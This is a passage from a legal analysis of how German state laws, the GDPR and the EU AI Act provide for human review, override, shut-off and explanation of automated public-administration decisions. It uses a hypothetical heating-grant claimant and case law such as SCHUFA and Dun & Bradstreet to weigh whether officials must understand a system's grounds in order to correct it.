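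An authority may not use this power where the interests of the people affected outweigh it. As a rule they do not, if any one of four conditions holds:

- The person has expressly and voluntarily consented.
- The person can file an ordinary objection, and the authority does not decide that objection fully automatically.
- The authority grants the application or follows the person's declaration, and the act does not interfere with anyone else's rights.
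- Nothing in the available information or the person's statements departs from the normal case, so there is no reason for an official to handle it.

Human review is therefore one of four alternatives, and an authority that relies on consent does not need it for this purpose. If an authority relies on the objection, Ms Kramer would get a human decision on it, but the refusal would stand while she waited. The section does not require the authority to tell her that a system refused the grant, or specify what the person deciding her objection must know about the system.

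The fourth condition changed before the law passed. The earlier draft, also called Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze*, required that the person already knew the authority's view of the facts and the law, or could readily recognise it without being given reasons. That was a modest test of whether the person could understand the decision. The final version resembles the tax rule and depends on whether the case is unusual. This is easier to build into software, but it protects Ms Kramer only if the system treats the gap between her declaration and its estimate as unusual.

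Authorities must announce a trial at least a month ahead and limit it to between one and two years. If they want to continue, they must submit an evaluation within a further year, and the state government can then permit permanent operation by regulation. Without an evaluation, the trial can run for at most one more year, and only with the consent of the supervisory authority and the interior ministry. Unlike a shut-off rule, this doesn't require staff to be able to stop the system on a given day, but it does force the authority to produce some evidence about outcomes. The ITEG leaves that largely to a single evaluation of the whole law.

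The same act limits people's right under EU data protection law to have wrong data about them corrected, which could matter for the stranger's register entry. Under the new section 9a of the state's data protection act, people cannot demand correction of data processed with AI systems as long as it would take disproportionate technical or financial effort, have considerable ecological consequences or seriously hamper the lawful purpose. The authority must instead use a filter or another suitable measure, if the effort is proportionate. Deleting a stray entry from Ms Kramer's file should take little effort, so she could probably still demand it. Someone whose wrong data had already been used to train a model might not be able to demand correction.

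Hamburg has also created a legal basis for using and training AI in public administration. Alexander Roßnagel, the data protection commissioner of Hesse, described it at a parliamentary hearing recorded in the Hessischer Landtag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025), where he also credited Schleswig-Holstein with the AI objection. He said states want such permissions because EU law does not let authorities justify data processing by their legitimate interests, as companies can, so they need a statute. Such a permission settles whether an authority may use a system, but not what an official can do about a wrong result.

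### Bavaria lets systems exercise discretion

Article 5(2) of Bavaria's Digital Act (Freistaat Bayern, *Art. 5 Digitalisierung von Staat und Verwaltung*) requires authorities to regularly check the equipment behind fully automated procedures for suitability, objectivity and economy. They must also back up any use of AI with "suitable" measures of control and legal protection. The article doesn't give officials a specific power to override or shut off a system, or applicants a specific right to human review. An authority could plausibly argue that the ordinary right to sue is suitable protection.

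The vagueness matters more now that the Bavarian parliament has passed the state government's fifth Modernisation Act. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the act will let AI make discretionary decisions in all areas of administration, and people can still challenge them in court. Florian Herrmann, head of the state chancellery, said the most sensible first uses were grants and public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits. The governing CSU and Free Voters voted for the act. Johannes Becher of the Greens called it a blank cheque without the limits or transparency that citizens need, and Horst Arnold of the SPD predicted a flood of lawsuits.

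Schleswig-Holstein declares such acts void, so the two states have taken opposite positions. The difference between bound and discretionary decisions also matters for human review. An official who reviews a bound decision can work out the right answer and compare it with the machine's. Where the authority has discretion, the machine is not necessarily wrong just because the official would have decided differently.

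Suppose 40 traders apply for 25 pitches at a town market and a machine-learning system ranks them. A rejected trader needs to know which considerations decided the ranking, because German courts check whether an authority used its discretion within the law and for its proper purpose. Under section 39 VwVfG, the reasons given for a discretionary decision should also reveal the considerations behind it. If nobody can explain why the system ranked the traders as it did, an official would have to rank all 40 again to defend the result, which would take up most of the time the system was meant to save.

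Herrmann replied to the critics that human decisions also fail in court, and that AI bases decisions on broader knowledge. The first point is true, but a court can ask an official what she took into account. It can learn what factors went into a system's decision only if someone can reconstruct them.

### Hesse's rejected bill: plausibility and reasons

In May 2025 the Green group in Hesse's state parliament (Fraktion BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN) introduced the *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung (HKIVerwG)*, a bill that would have set much more specific duties. It copied Schleswig-Holstein's AI objection almost word for word but extended it to some forms of decision support, so people could have objected whenever a high-risk or profiling system had prepared the decision. The bill took its high-risk category mainly from the EU's AI Act and defined profiling as evaluating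 personal aspects such as someone's economic situation.

An income estimate fits that definition of profiling, so under the Hessian bill Ms Kramer could have demanded a new decision by a human even if a caseworker had seen 32,400 euros on the screen and clicked "accept". In Schleswig-Holstein, she would lose the AI objection because of that click. The Hessian bill also adopted the EU definition of an AI system, which covers systems whether or not they adapt after they go into use, so an authority could not have avoided the rules by freezing the model's weights. Every six months, authorities would have had to report to a central office the problems that AI objections brought to light.

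For decision support, one of the bill's two duties for officials was to test the plausibility of every output that prepared an action affecting people outside the authority. The Greens wanted this to counter automation bias and described it as a rough check whose depth should match the effect on fundamental rights. Such a check would catch an income of three million euros, but a figure of 32,400 is plausible for a household, so the official would have noticed the error only by comparing the figure with the declaration.

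Philipp Richter, who represented the data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate at the hearing on 6 November 2025, saw a similar weakness. He expected heavy caseloads and short staffing to push officials to follow the system's output quickly, with little checking. He proposed a checklist of specific, documented checks so that officials couldn't simply sign off. He considered a plausibility check adequate when a system only prepared the facts of a case, but not when it also applied the law or prepared a discretionary decision.

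Under the other duty, an official who decided with the help of a high-risk or profiling system would have had to state the main reasons for following or rejecting its recommendation. The bill made exceptions for imminent danger and for systems that did not materially influence the result, such as software that only sorts documents. The duty would have applied to a system that proposed the amount of a benefit.

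This comes closer than anything in the ITEG to requiring an official to engage with a particular result. But the official would have had to explain a choice, not how the model reached its figure. A caseworker who wrote "I followed the estimate because the tax and register data support it" would at least have had to look at the data, and might have found the stranger's entry. But the bill did not rule out "I followed it because the system is usually accurate" as a reason. How much the duty achieved would have depended on whether courts accepted that kind of reason.

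Oddly, the special duty to give reasons applied when an official decided with a system's help but not when the system issued the decision alone. Richter recommended extending it to fully automated acts. That would have been hard without some method of explaining the system's output, because no official would have chosen to follow it.

Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at TU Darmstadt, called the bill's description of AI systems as "black boxes" outdated, because only certain classes of model are opaque and others, such as decision trees, are explainable by design. He suggested a plain account for everyone and technical documentation for specialists. His objection supports a rule that varies with the model. An authority can fairly be expected to explain each result if it uses a short decision tree for the income test, and could have to justify choosing an opaque model instead.

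Roßnagel also told the hearing that nobody had yet used the AI objection in Schleswig-Holstein. He did not know whether the state's authorities made automated decisions at all, and he presumed that suitable cases had not arisen. His account is second-hand, since he is an official from another state, and he said the right was about two years old when it was more than three. It also fits poorly with the 2021 memorandum, in which Schleswig-Holstein's government described highly automated systems already in use. Those systems may fall outside the ITEG's definition or run at level 1, or the people affected may never have received proper instructions. The absence of objections shows little about whether the decisions were good.

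Roßnagel nevertheless defended the AI objection as a fair balance to automation. He expected some people to object to every automated decision on principle, but thought the time saved on other cases would outweigh the extra work. Richter added that many areas of German administration no longer have an ordinary objection procedure, so a person's first step against a decision is a lawsuit. In those areas, an AI objection would let people challenge an automated decision without first going to court.

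In April 2026 the Greens proposed changes (Fraktion BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN, *Änderungsantrag*) that adopted Richter's suggestion to mention margins of assessment alongside discretion in the rule on full automation. The changes also narrowed a planned public register of AI systems, but they did not include his checklist or his wider duty to give reasons. On 12 May the digital affairs committee recommended rejecting the bill. The CDU, SPD and AfD voted for that recommendation, the Greens voted against it, and the FDP was absent (Hessischer Landtag, *Beschlussprotokoll*, 2026). Parliament then rejected the bill at third reading (Hessischer Landtag, *Beschlussprotokoll PL 68*, 2026), so the duties to check plausibility and give reasons remain untested in Hesse.

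### The Constitutional Court on police data analysis

The Federal Constitutional Court has dealt with opaque systems in policing, where much more is at stake than a grant. On 16 February 2023, it ruled on police laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed automated analysis of stored data. Police in Hesse already used hessenDATA, a platform based on software from the American company Palantir, to link previously separate databases. Such databases can also hold records on witnesses and victims.

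The Court held that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, which is a person's right to decide in principle how their own data is disclosed and used. Linking stored data can produce new knowledge about a person, so the analysis needs a justification beyond the one for collecting the data. Both laws allowed such analysis to prevent crime without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

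The Court required stricter conditions the more heavily an analysis intrudes on people's rights. The severity of the intrusion depends partly on the method. It increases when the method yields broader and deeper insights about people, is more prone to error and discrimination, or uses software whose links are harder to follow. A method that is hard to follow can still be lawful, but the legislature must confine it to more serious dangers or limit it in other ways.

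The Court said that self-learning systems could be particularly intrusive. Officers using ordinary software apply patterns that they can justify from their knowledge of crime, while a learning system may develop its own patterns and base further conclusions on them. The Court warned that such systems could move further and further from their human programming and that their results could become harder to follow, so that the state could lose control of them. It also pointed to the risk of hidden manipulation when private companies or other states supply the software, and to the difficulty of preventing discriminatory algorithms. To allow analysis under less strict conditions, a legislature must restrict the data and the methods, including by expressly excluding self-learning systems.

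The judgment gives some support to the claim that control requires understanding, because the Court directly linked the two for decision-support systems. But its remedy was for parliament to set limits in advance. The judgment does not settle what an official must understand when reviewing a single case or require an explanation for each result.

Its reasoning applies only partly to benefits. The income model also combines registers to infer something new about Ms Kramer, and the stranger's entry is the kind of error the Court had in mind. However, the authority needs to know her income anyway, and if the estimate is wrong, she is refused a grant she can still claim. A wrong police analysis could put her under surveillance without her ever finding out. An authority could reasonably argue that a less traceable method is acceptable for the grant, provided she has an effective way to correct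 the result.

Hesse, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg responded to the judgment by writing new provisions rather than giving up the technique. Hesse rewrote its section in the summer of 2023. Bavaria gave its police a legal basis for analysis across databases in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg did so in November 2025. Training AI is a further problem. At the Hessian hearing, Richter noted that security law had special rules for applying automated methods but none for training. He recommended separate training rules for the police and the domestic intelligence service, because the Greens' general rule would otherwise have covered them too.

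### The rules side by side

The table compares what each provision itself guarantees, together with the closest general procedural rules. EU law applies alongside all of them. The table leaves out Hamburg's permission and the police laws. "Ordinary objection" means the general remedy, where the law still provides one.

| Rule | Notice | Human review | Override | Shut-off | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
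| Schleswig-Holstein, ITEG | On every decision | AI objection at levels 2 and 3 | Any responsible employee | Must be possible at any time | General description of the decision logic |
| Hesse, Green bill (rejected 2026) | On written acts by AI, or prepared by high-risk or profiling systems | AI objection, including some decision support | Implied: official may reject a recommendation | None | Official's reasons for following or rejecting certain systems |
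| Bavaria, Digital Act, Art. 5(2) | None | Only "suitable" legal protection | None | None | None |
| Baden-Württemberg, s. 17a | None | Ordinary objection decided by a human, as one of four alternatives | None | None, but trials expire | None |
| Federal, s. 35a VwVfG | None | Ordinary objection | General power to withdraw acts | None | Legal grounds, with an exemption for automated acts |
| Tax, s. 155(4) AO | None | Free-text field before the decision, ordinary objection after it | Officials can select cases and correct assessments under general rules | None | Legal grounds, with the same exemption |
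| Social benefits, s. 31a SGB X | None | Official takes the case if there is reason to; ordinary objection | Duty to withdraw wrongful refusals | None | Legal grounds, on request within a year if omitted |

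## What European Union law requires of human oversight

Two European Union regulations apply alongside the German rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers automated decisions about people, whatever kind of software makes them. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems, but its main oversight duties apply only to those classed as high-risk. Both regulations bind authorities directly and take precedence over conflicting state law.

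The one-line income test falls under the GDPR but not the AI Act, because the Act defines an AI system as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output. The learned model falls under both, even if its weights no longer change after training.

### The ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing Ms Kramer a grant plainly has legal effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so an authority can break it even if nobody invokes the right.

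The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if:

- a contract with the person makes it necessary
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests
- the person explicitly consents

Public authorities mostly rely on authorisation by law. The German provisions on automated tax assessments and social benefits provide such authorisation, and section 35a VwVfG requires it. Consent is a weaker basis, because someone who needs a grant is hardly free to refuse.

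When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires at least human intervention by the organisation, a chance for the person to express a view, and a right to contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not extend these safeguards to decisions authorised by law, so on the wording alone, a legislature could protect Ms Kramer in some other way, for instance through random checks of automated refusals. The EU's parallel directive for police and criminal justice is stricter. It expressly requires a right to human intervention whenever a law permits an automated decision.

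The Court has since narrowed this difference. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, it reasoned from the GDPR's preamble that the measures in a national law must include at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest the decision. It added duties to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise and correct errors, and prevent discrimination.

If that reasoning applies to public authorities, some German rules look inadequate. An ordinary objection is probably enough, because an official reconsiders the case. But where the objection procedure no longer exists, a person has to sue, and a judge's ruling is not human intervention by the authority. Bavaria's requirement of "suitable" legal protection has the same weakness if the authority offers only a right to sue.

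The case concerned a private credit agency, and the passage is not part of the Court's formal ruling. A state government could raise both points, but the Court was describing what any national law must contain if it relies on this exception, and the states are relying on it.

Article 22 does not specify what the person who intervenes must know. In 2018 guidelines, the European data protection authorities wrote that reviewers need the authority and ability to change the decision and should consider all relevant data, including anything the person affected adds. An official with Ms Kramer's payslips could do that without knowing how the model works.

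### When a score counts as the decision

Because the ban covers only "solely" automated decisions, an authority might try to avoid it by having an official sign each one. The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) makes that harder. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

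On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also saw a gap in legal protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. The lender would have to give OQ an explanation but lack the information to do so, and the agency, which had the information, would have no duty to provide it.

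Suppose a caseworker sees the estimate of 32,400 euros and clicks "accept", as staff do for nearly every application. Ms Kramer could not raise an AI objection under the ITEG, because the system is only at level 1. But under the SCHUFA test, the estimate might already be an automated decision, in which case the authority would need a law that authorises it and provides for human intervention.

Whether the test carries over depends on which part of the Court's reasoning matters more. OQ's problem arose because two organisations each held half of the information OQ needed. An authority that runs its own model holds both halves, so its situation is much closer to OQ's case if an outside company or another public body calculates the estimate. The Court's other reason, that the score practically determines the outcome, applies whoever calculates it.

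To assess its own position, an authority could count how often its staff depart from the estimate. If they rarely do, the authority would find it hard to deny that they draw strongly on the estimates. This would not prove that they defer to the system, because the estimates may be right.

### What a person can demand as an explanation

Under Article 15(1)(h) GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Articles 13 and 14 GDPR require organisations to provide this information without being asked when they obtain the data. EU law therefore requires a notice that the federal rules on automated acts do not, although people are more likely to miss a line in a privacy policy than a notice on the decision itself.

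In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a person known as CK a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found CK's finances insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to enforce it. CK challenged this, and another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

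The judgment of 27 February 2025 requires an organisation to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The Court suggested that stating how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

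This is probably the most useful right Ms Kramer has. An account of the data used in her case should show the stranger's register entry, which the ITEG's general list of sources and categories would not. The authority could also write that the estimate would have been below 30,000 euros without the entry, if that is true. Staff could check this by removing the entry and rerunning the model, without needing to understand how it calculates the estimate.

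The Court also held that a model's complexity does not excuse an authority from explaining its decisions. An authority that chooses a model with several hundred interacting variables must still explain Ms Kramer's result to her. This comes close to prohibiting models whose results nobody can explain, but it does not prohibit models that nobody understands as a whole, provided the authority can give a true and useful account of an individual decision.

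An organisation that relies on trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet did, must submit the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. However, Article 23 GDPR lets legislatures restrict information rights for aims such as taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

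The Court required an explanation because people need one to contest a decision effectively. It did not have to decide what the reviewer needs. Still, once an authority has prepared an explanation for Ms Kramer, it has little reason to withhold it from the official who reviews her case.

### Which public services are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists areas in which a stand-alone AI system can be high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they include schools, jobs, policing, migration, the courts and essential services. The entry on essential services covers systems that assess whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A means-tested heating grant very probably counts as such assistance.

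A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. Estimating someone's income is a form of profiling, so the income model would be high-risk even if an official made the final decision.

Many other public decisions fall outside this class. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example of systems that are not high-risk, though it warns that biases in them can shut groups out of public services. The duties described below would generally not apply to market admissions or simple building permits, two of Bavaria's first candidates for AI with discretion. An individual trader refused a market pitch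 would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 is the AI Act's main provision on human oversight. It applies mainly to the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system but can be an authority that builds its own. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* begins by requiring that systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the authority to carry out.

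This rule does not require a human to approve every decision. A system that refuses grants by itself can comply if the oversight matches the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which the authority uses it. The provider must deliver the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

They must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This clause expressly requires them to understand what the system can and cannot do. Suppose tests show that the income model is wrong by more than 5,000 euros for one household in twenty, and more often for people with common names. An official who knows this understands an important limitation without knowing any of the model's weights, and has a reason to check Ms Kramer's 5,400-euro gap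 again.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the clause sets no standard for how often an official must catch an error. A provider might put a warning in the manual or on the screen, although only experiments can show whether such warnings change what officials do.

The next ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". On a modest reading, the official has to know that 32,400 euros is a statistical estimate, not a finding about Ms Kramer's actual income. On a more demanding reading, the official also has to know what raised the figure, because otherwise nobody can tell how much to rely on it.

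The reference to interpretation tools is the best textual support in the AI Act for the demanding reading, under which oversight requires an explanation of the individual result. Such tools typically show which inputs influenced a result. But the text only requires overseers to take available tools into account and does not expressly require the provider to supply any, so the modest reading is probably the legal minimum.

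Overseers must also be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This clause does not mention understanding, and the official does not have to show that the system made a mistake. The same is true of the override in the ITEG. The power in Article 14 therefore does not depend on the official having interpreted anything. However, the article's purpose could sensibly be read as requiring all the abilities together, so that an override without interpretation is not effective oversight.

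Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Standing still is usually safe for an industrial robot, but if a benefits system stops, it could mean that nobody receives any money. Unlike the ITEG, Article 14 does not require staff to take over the work, so an authority could have a working stop button and no one to process the applications.

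Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera footage. The authority may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 14 requires no comparable double check for refusals of benefits. National or EU law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum where it considers it disproportionate. The two people can verify a match without understanding the model, for example by comparing the images.

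### What the authority has to know and do

The authority needs information from the provider to carry out the oversight that Article 14 requires. *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups and the input data the system needs.

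If the supplier could foresee that the model confuses people who share a name, the instructions should warn the authority. The supplier must include information on how to explain an output only "where applicable", so it could argue that its model offers no way to explain one. The instructions go to the authority, and Article 13 gives Ms Kramer no right to see them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the authority itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This goes further than the ITEG, which requires no special training for the reviewer. But Article 26 lets the authority decide how to organise the work and sets no maximum caseload. An official who holds a certificate but must review four hundred files a day might formally qualify, although it would be hard to say that they have the "necessary support".

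The authority must also:

- ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system according to the instructions
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system that makes or assists in making decisions about them

The duty to inform covers decision support, so it still applies when an official signs the decision. Six months of logs would cover the one-month period for an AI objection. But they might not help someone who asks for a review under section 44 SGB X two years later, unless the authority keeps them longer.

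Article 26 also requires an authority to suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must also inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. EU law is stricter here than the ITEG, which only requires that a shut-off be possible. A pattern of wrong refusals could give the authority reason to suspect such a risk, even if nobody knows the technical cause.

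The 2026 amendments weakened Article 4's more general duty to train staff. The article originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way. They must now support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The amendments did not change the requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

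### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 applies when an authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

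The right under Article 86 covers decisions that an official formally makes, so Ms Kramer would keep it even if the official only clicked "accept". It applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. She would use the GDPR for a fully automated refusal, while Article 86 mainly adds a right where a system supports an official's decision. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because of this overlap and because it covers only high-risk systems.

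It is less clear than under the GDPR how much the explanation must contain. The authority might write: "A model estimated your income at 32,400 euros from tax, housing and register data, and we adopted the estimate." That describes the system's role, and arguably the main elements of the decision, but does not reveal the stranger's entry. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that view, the sentence would be inadequate, because Ms Kramer could dispute the figure but not find out why it was wrong.

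The table shows which duties expressly demand understanding. None of them expressly requires anyone to be able to follow the model's whole calculation.

| Provision | What it requires | Does the wording demand understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 22(3) | Human intervention and a chance to contest | No |
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Yes, by the person affected |
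| AI Act, Art. 13 | Transparency that lets the authority interpret the output | Yes, of the output |
| Art. 14(4)(a) | Knowledge of capacities and limitations | Yes, of what the system can and cannot do |
| Art. 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias | No, only of a human tendency |
| Art. 14(4)(c) | Correct interpretation of the output | Yes, of the output |
| Art. 14(4)(d) | Power to disregard or override | No |
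| Art. 14(4)(e) | Power to intervene or stop | No |
| Art. 26(2) | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Only as part of "competence" |
| Art. 26(5) | Monitoring, and suspension if there may be a risk | No |
| Art. 86 | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Yes, by the person affected |

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The legislators said they postponed the date because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of the three articles.

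The right in Article 86 still applies from the general starting date, 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed until December 2027. An authority could argue that no such system legally exists until then. Ms Kramer could reply that Annex III already describes the system, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right. The authority's argument fits the structure of the Act better, but her reply is reasonable, and a court may have to decide.

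A further transition rule favours systems already in use. If a provider placed a high-risk system on the market or put it into service before the new starting date, the Act's rules for such systems apply only once its design changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline appears in the official text's paragraph on existing systems, so a new type of system introduced in 2028 should comply from the start. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the deadline without limiting it to existing systems.

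If Ms Kramer's authority has used the same model since 2025, it may therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The transition rule refers to the Act as a whole, so it probably delays Article 86 for that model too. The preamble extends the longer deadline to every unit of the same type and model, provided that at least one was lawfully on the market or in service in time. An office could therefore buy a copy in 2029 and still use the longer deadline. Suppliers have an incentive to sell a first copy before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged, even if a redesign would make the model easier to understand.

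### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate package that would amend the GDPR. Article 22 would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and authorisation by law would remain one of them. The direct effect on public authorities would therefore be smaller than on companies, which could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticises the package for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, warns that it would make automated decisions easier.

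The member states' governments seem to have resisted the change. The first compromise draft in the Council appeared to drop the amendments to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The presidency of the Council of the European Union (2026) later circulated another revised text for a meeting on 27 May. It is unclear what the final version will contain. The present Article 22 applies until an amendment takes effect.

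### What EU law leaves to the states

Under the GDPR, a state may refuse to authorise automated decisions, as Schleswig-Holstein does for discretionary acts, or authorise them with safeguards stricter than the minimum, but it may not authorise them without suitable safeguards. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice expressed serious doubts that a German federal provision on credit scoring was compatible with EU law, and left the referring court to examine it. A state court could likewise refer Bavaria's or Baden-Württemberg's rules to the Court.

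EU law also narrows exceptions in state law. An authority in Schleswig-Holstein may withhold an algorithm from the public to protect a supplier's trade secrets. But if Ms Kramer asks for an explanation of an automated refusal, the authority cannot use that exception to reject her request. It must let the data protection authority or a court weigh her interests against the supplier's. Baden-Württemberg's limit on the right to correct data processed with AI is valid only if it meets the GDPR's conditions for restricting people's rights.

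The AI Act is harder to reconcile with member states' own rules because it aims to create a single market. According to its preamble, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. The Act expressly lets states keep rules that are more favourable to workers, which could imply that it leaves less room for stricter rules elsewhere.

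But Article 26 also preserves other duties that national law imposes on deployers. The ITEG's notice, takeover duty and AI objection regulate how an authority treats applicants and fit this description well. Schleswig-Holstein's government took a similar view when it proposed its 2026 bill.

A stronger state rule, such as a ban on state offices using any model whose calculation a caseworker could not follow, would be more open to challenge. A supplier whose neural network met every requirement of the AI Act might complain that the ban closed off part of the market. The state could answer that it was deciding how its own offices work, and that the Act does not oblige authorities to use AI. That answer is persuasive for the state's own offices, but would be much weaker if the state tried to impose the rule on private companies.

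State law also imposes some duties earlier. An authority in Schleswig-Holstein that keeps an existing high-risk system unchanged may not have to comply with Article 14 until August 2030, but the ITEG already requires it to have a process for switching off systems the law covers and giving the work to staff.

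## The view that officials cannot intervene in what they cannot understand

An official in Schleswig-Holstein may replace an income estimate without knowing how the system arrived at it, and the override power in Article 14 of the AI Act does not depend on such knowledge either. Critics consider powers like these empty, because officials who cannot see why a system refused a grant cannot tell which refusals to overrule. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

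1. An official can correct a wrong decision only after recognising that it is wrong.
2. To recognise that, the official has to compare the system's grounds with the facts of the case and with the law.
3. The official can make this comparison only with access to those grounds, in a form the official understands.
4. Without that access, therefore, an official cannot correct wrong decisions, whatever powers the law grants.

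"Grounds" here means whatever led the system to its result, such as the register entry that raised Ms Kramer's estimate, not the legal grounds in her refusal letter.

An official can hardly correct errors reliably without recognising them. Reversing every tenth refusal at random would fix some mistakes by luck and create others. But the official does not have to find the error, since Ms Kramer can point it out and send her payslips.

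The premise about comparing grounds is weaker because, in a bound decision like Ms Kramer's, payslips can prove the refusal wrong whatever the system's grounds were.

Checking only results misses errors that have not yet changed a result. Suppose Mr Brandt earns 31,000 euros, but the system puts his income at 38,000 because his file also contains a stranger's entry. The refusal is correct even on his real income, so an official who checks only the result will leave the entry in the file. If he earns 28,000 euros the following year, the system may wrongly refuse him. An official who had compared the grounds for the first refusal with the facts could have removed the entry then.

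### Results that no document can confirm

The argument is much harder to answer when officials have no record, such as a payslip, to check the result against. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in its TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people who review credit scores or evaluations of job performance often have no natural baseline for judging the result. A credit score is a prediction, and no document shows what it should have been. The reviewer can only check whether the score rests on true data and on factors that the law allows, which requires knowing the grounds for it. The EDPS therefore sees clear advantages in using models that are interpretable by design for such decisions.

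Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the view a more general basis. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and define a person's oversight as effective if and only if that person has:

- causal power, meaning that they can really change the system's result or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it
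- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it through, which a bored or exhausted person may not manage
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly

The override in Schleswig-Holstein's ITEG gives officials causal power over automated decisions. But that power doesn't help Ms Kramer if an official looking at a thousand refusals cannot tell that hers is one of the wrong ones.

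Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, an official who signs refusals without knowing enough about them is not morally responsible for the errors, even if the authority has attributed every refusal to that official, as the ITEG requires. They warn against equating moral responsibility with legal responsibility. Their account still explains part of the critics' objection to a human signature, which can make officials answerable for mistakes they had no means of noticing. The EDPS likewise warns against using supervisors as scapegoats when a system fails.

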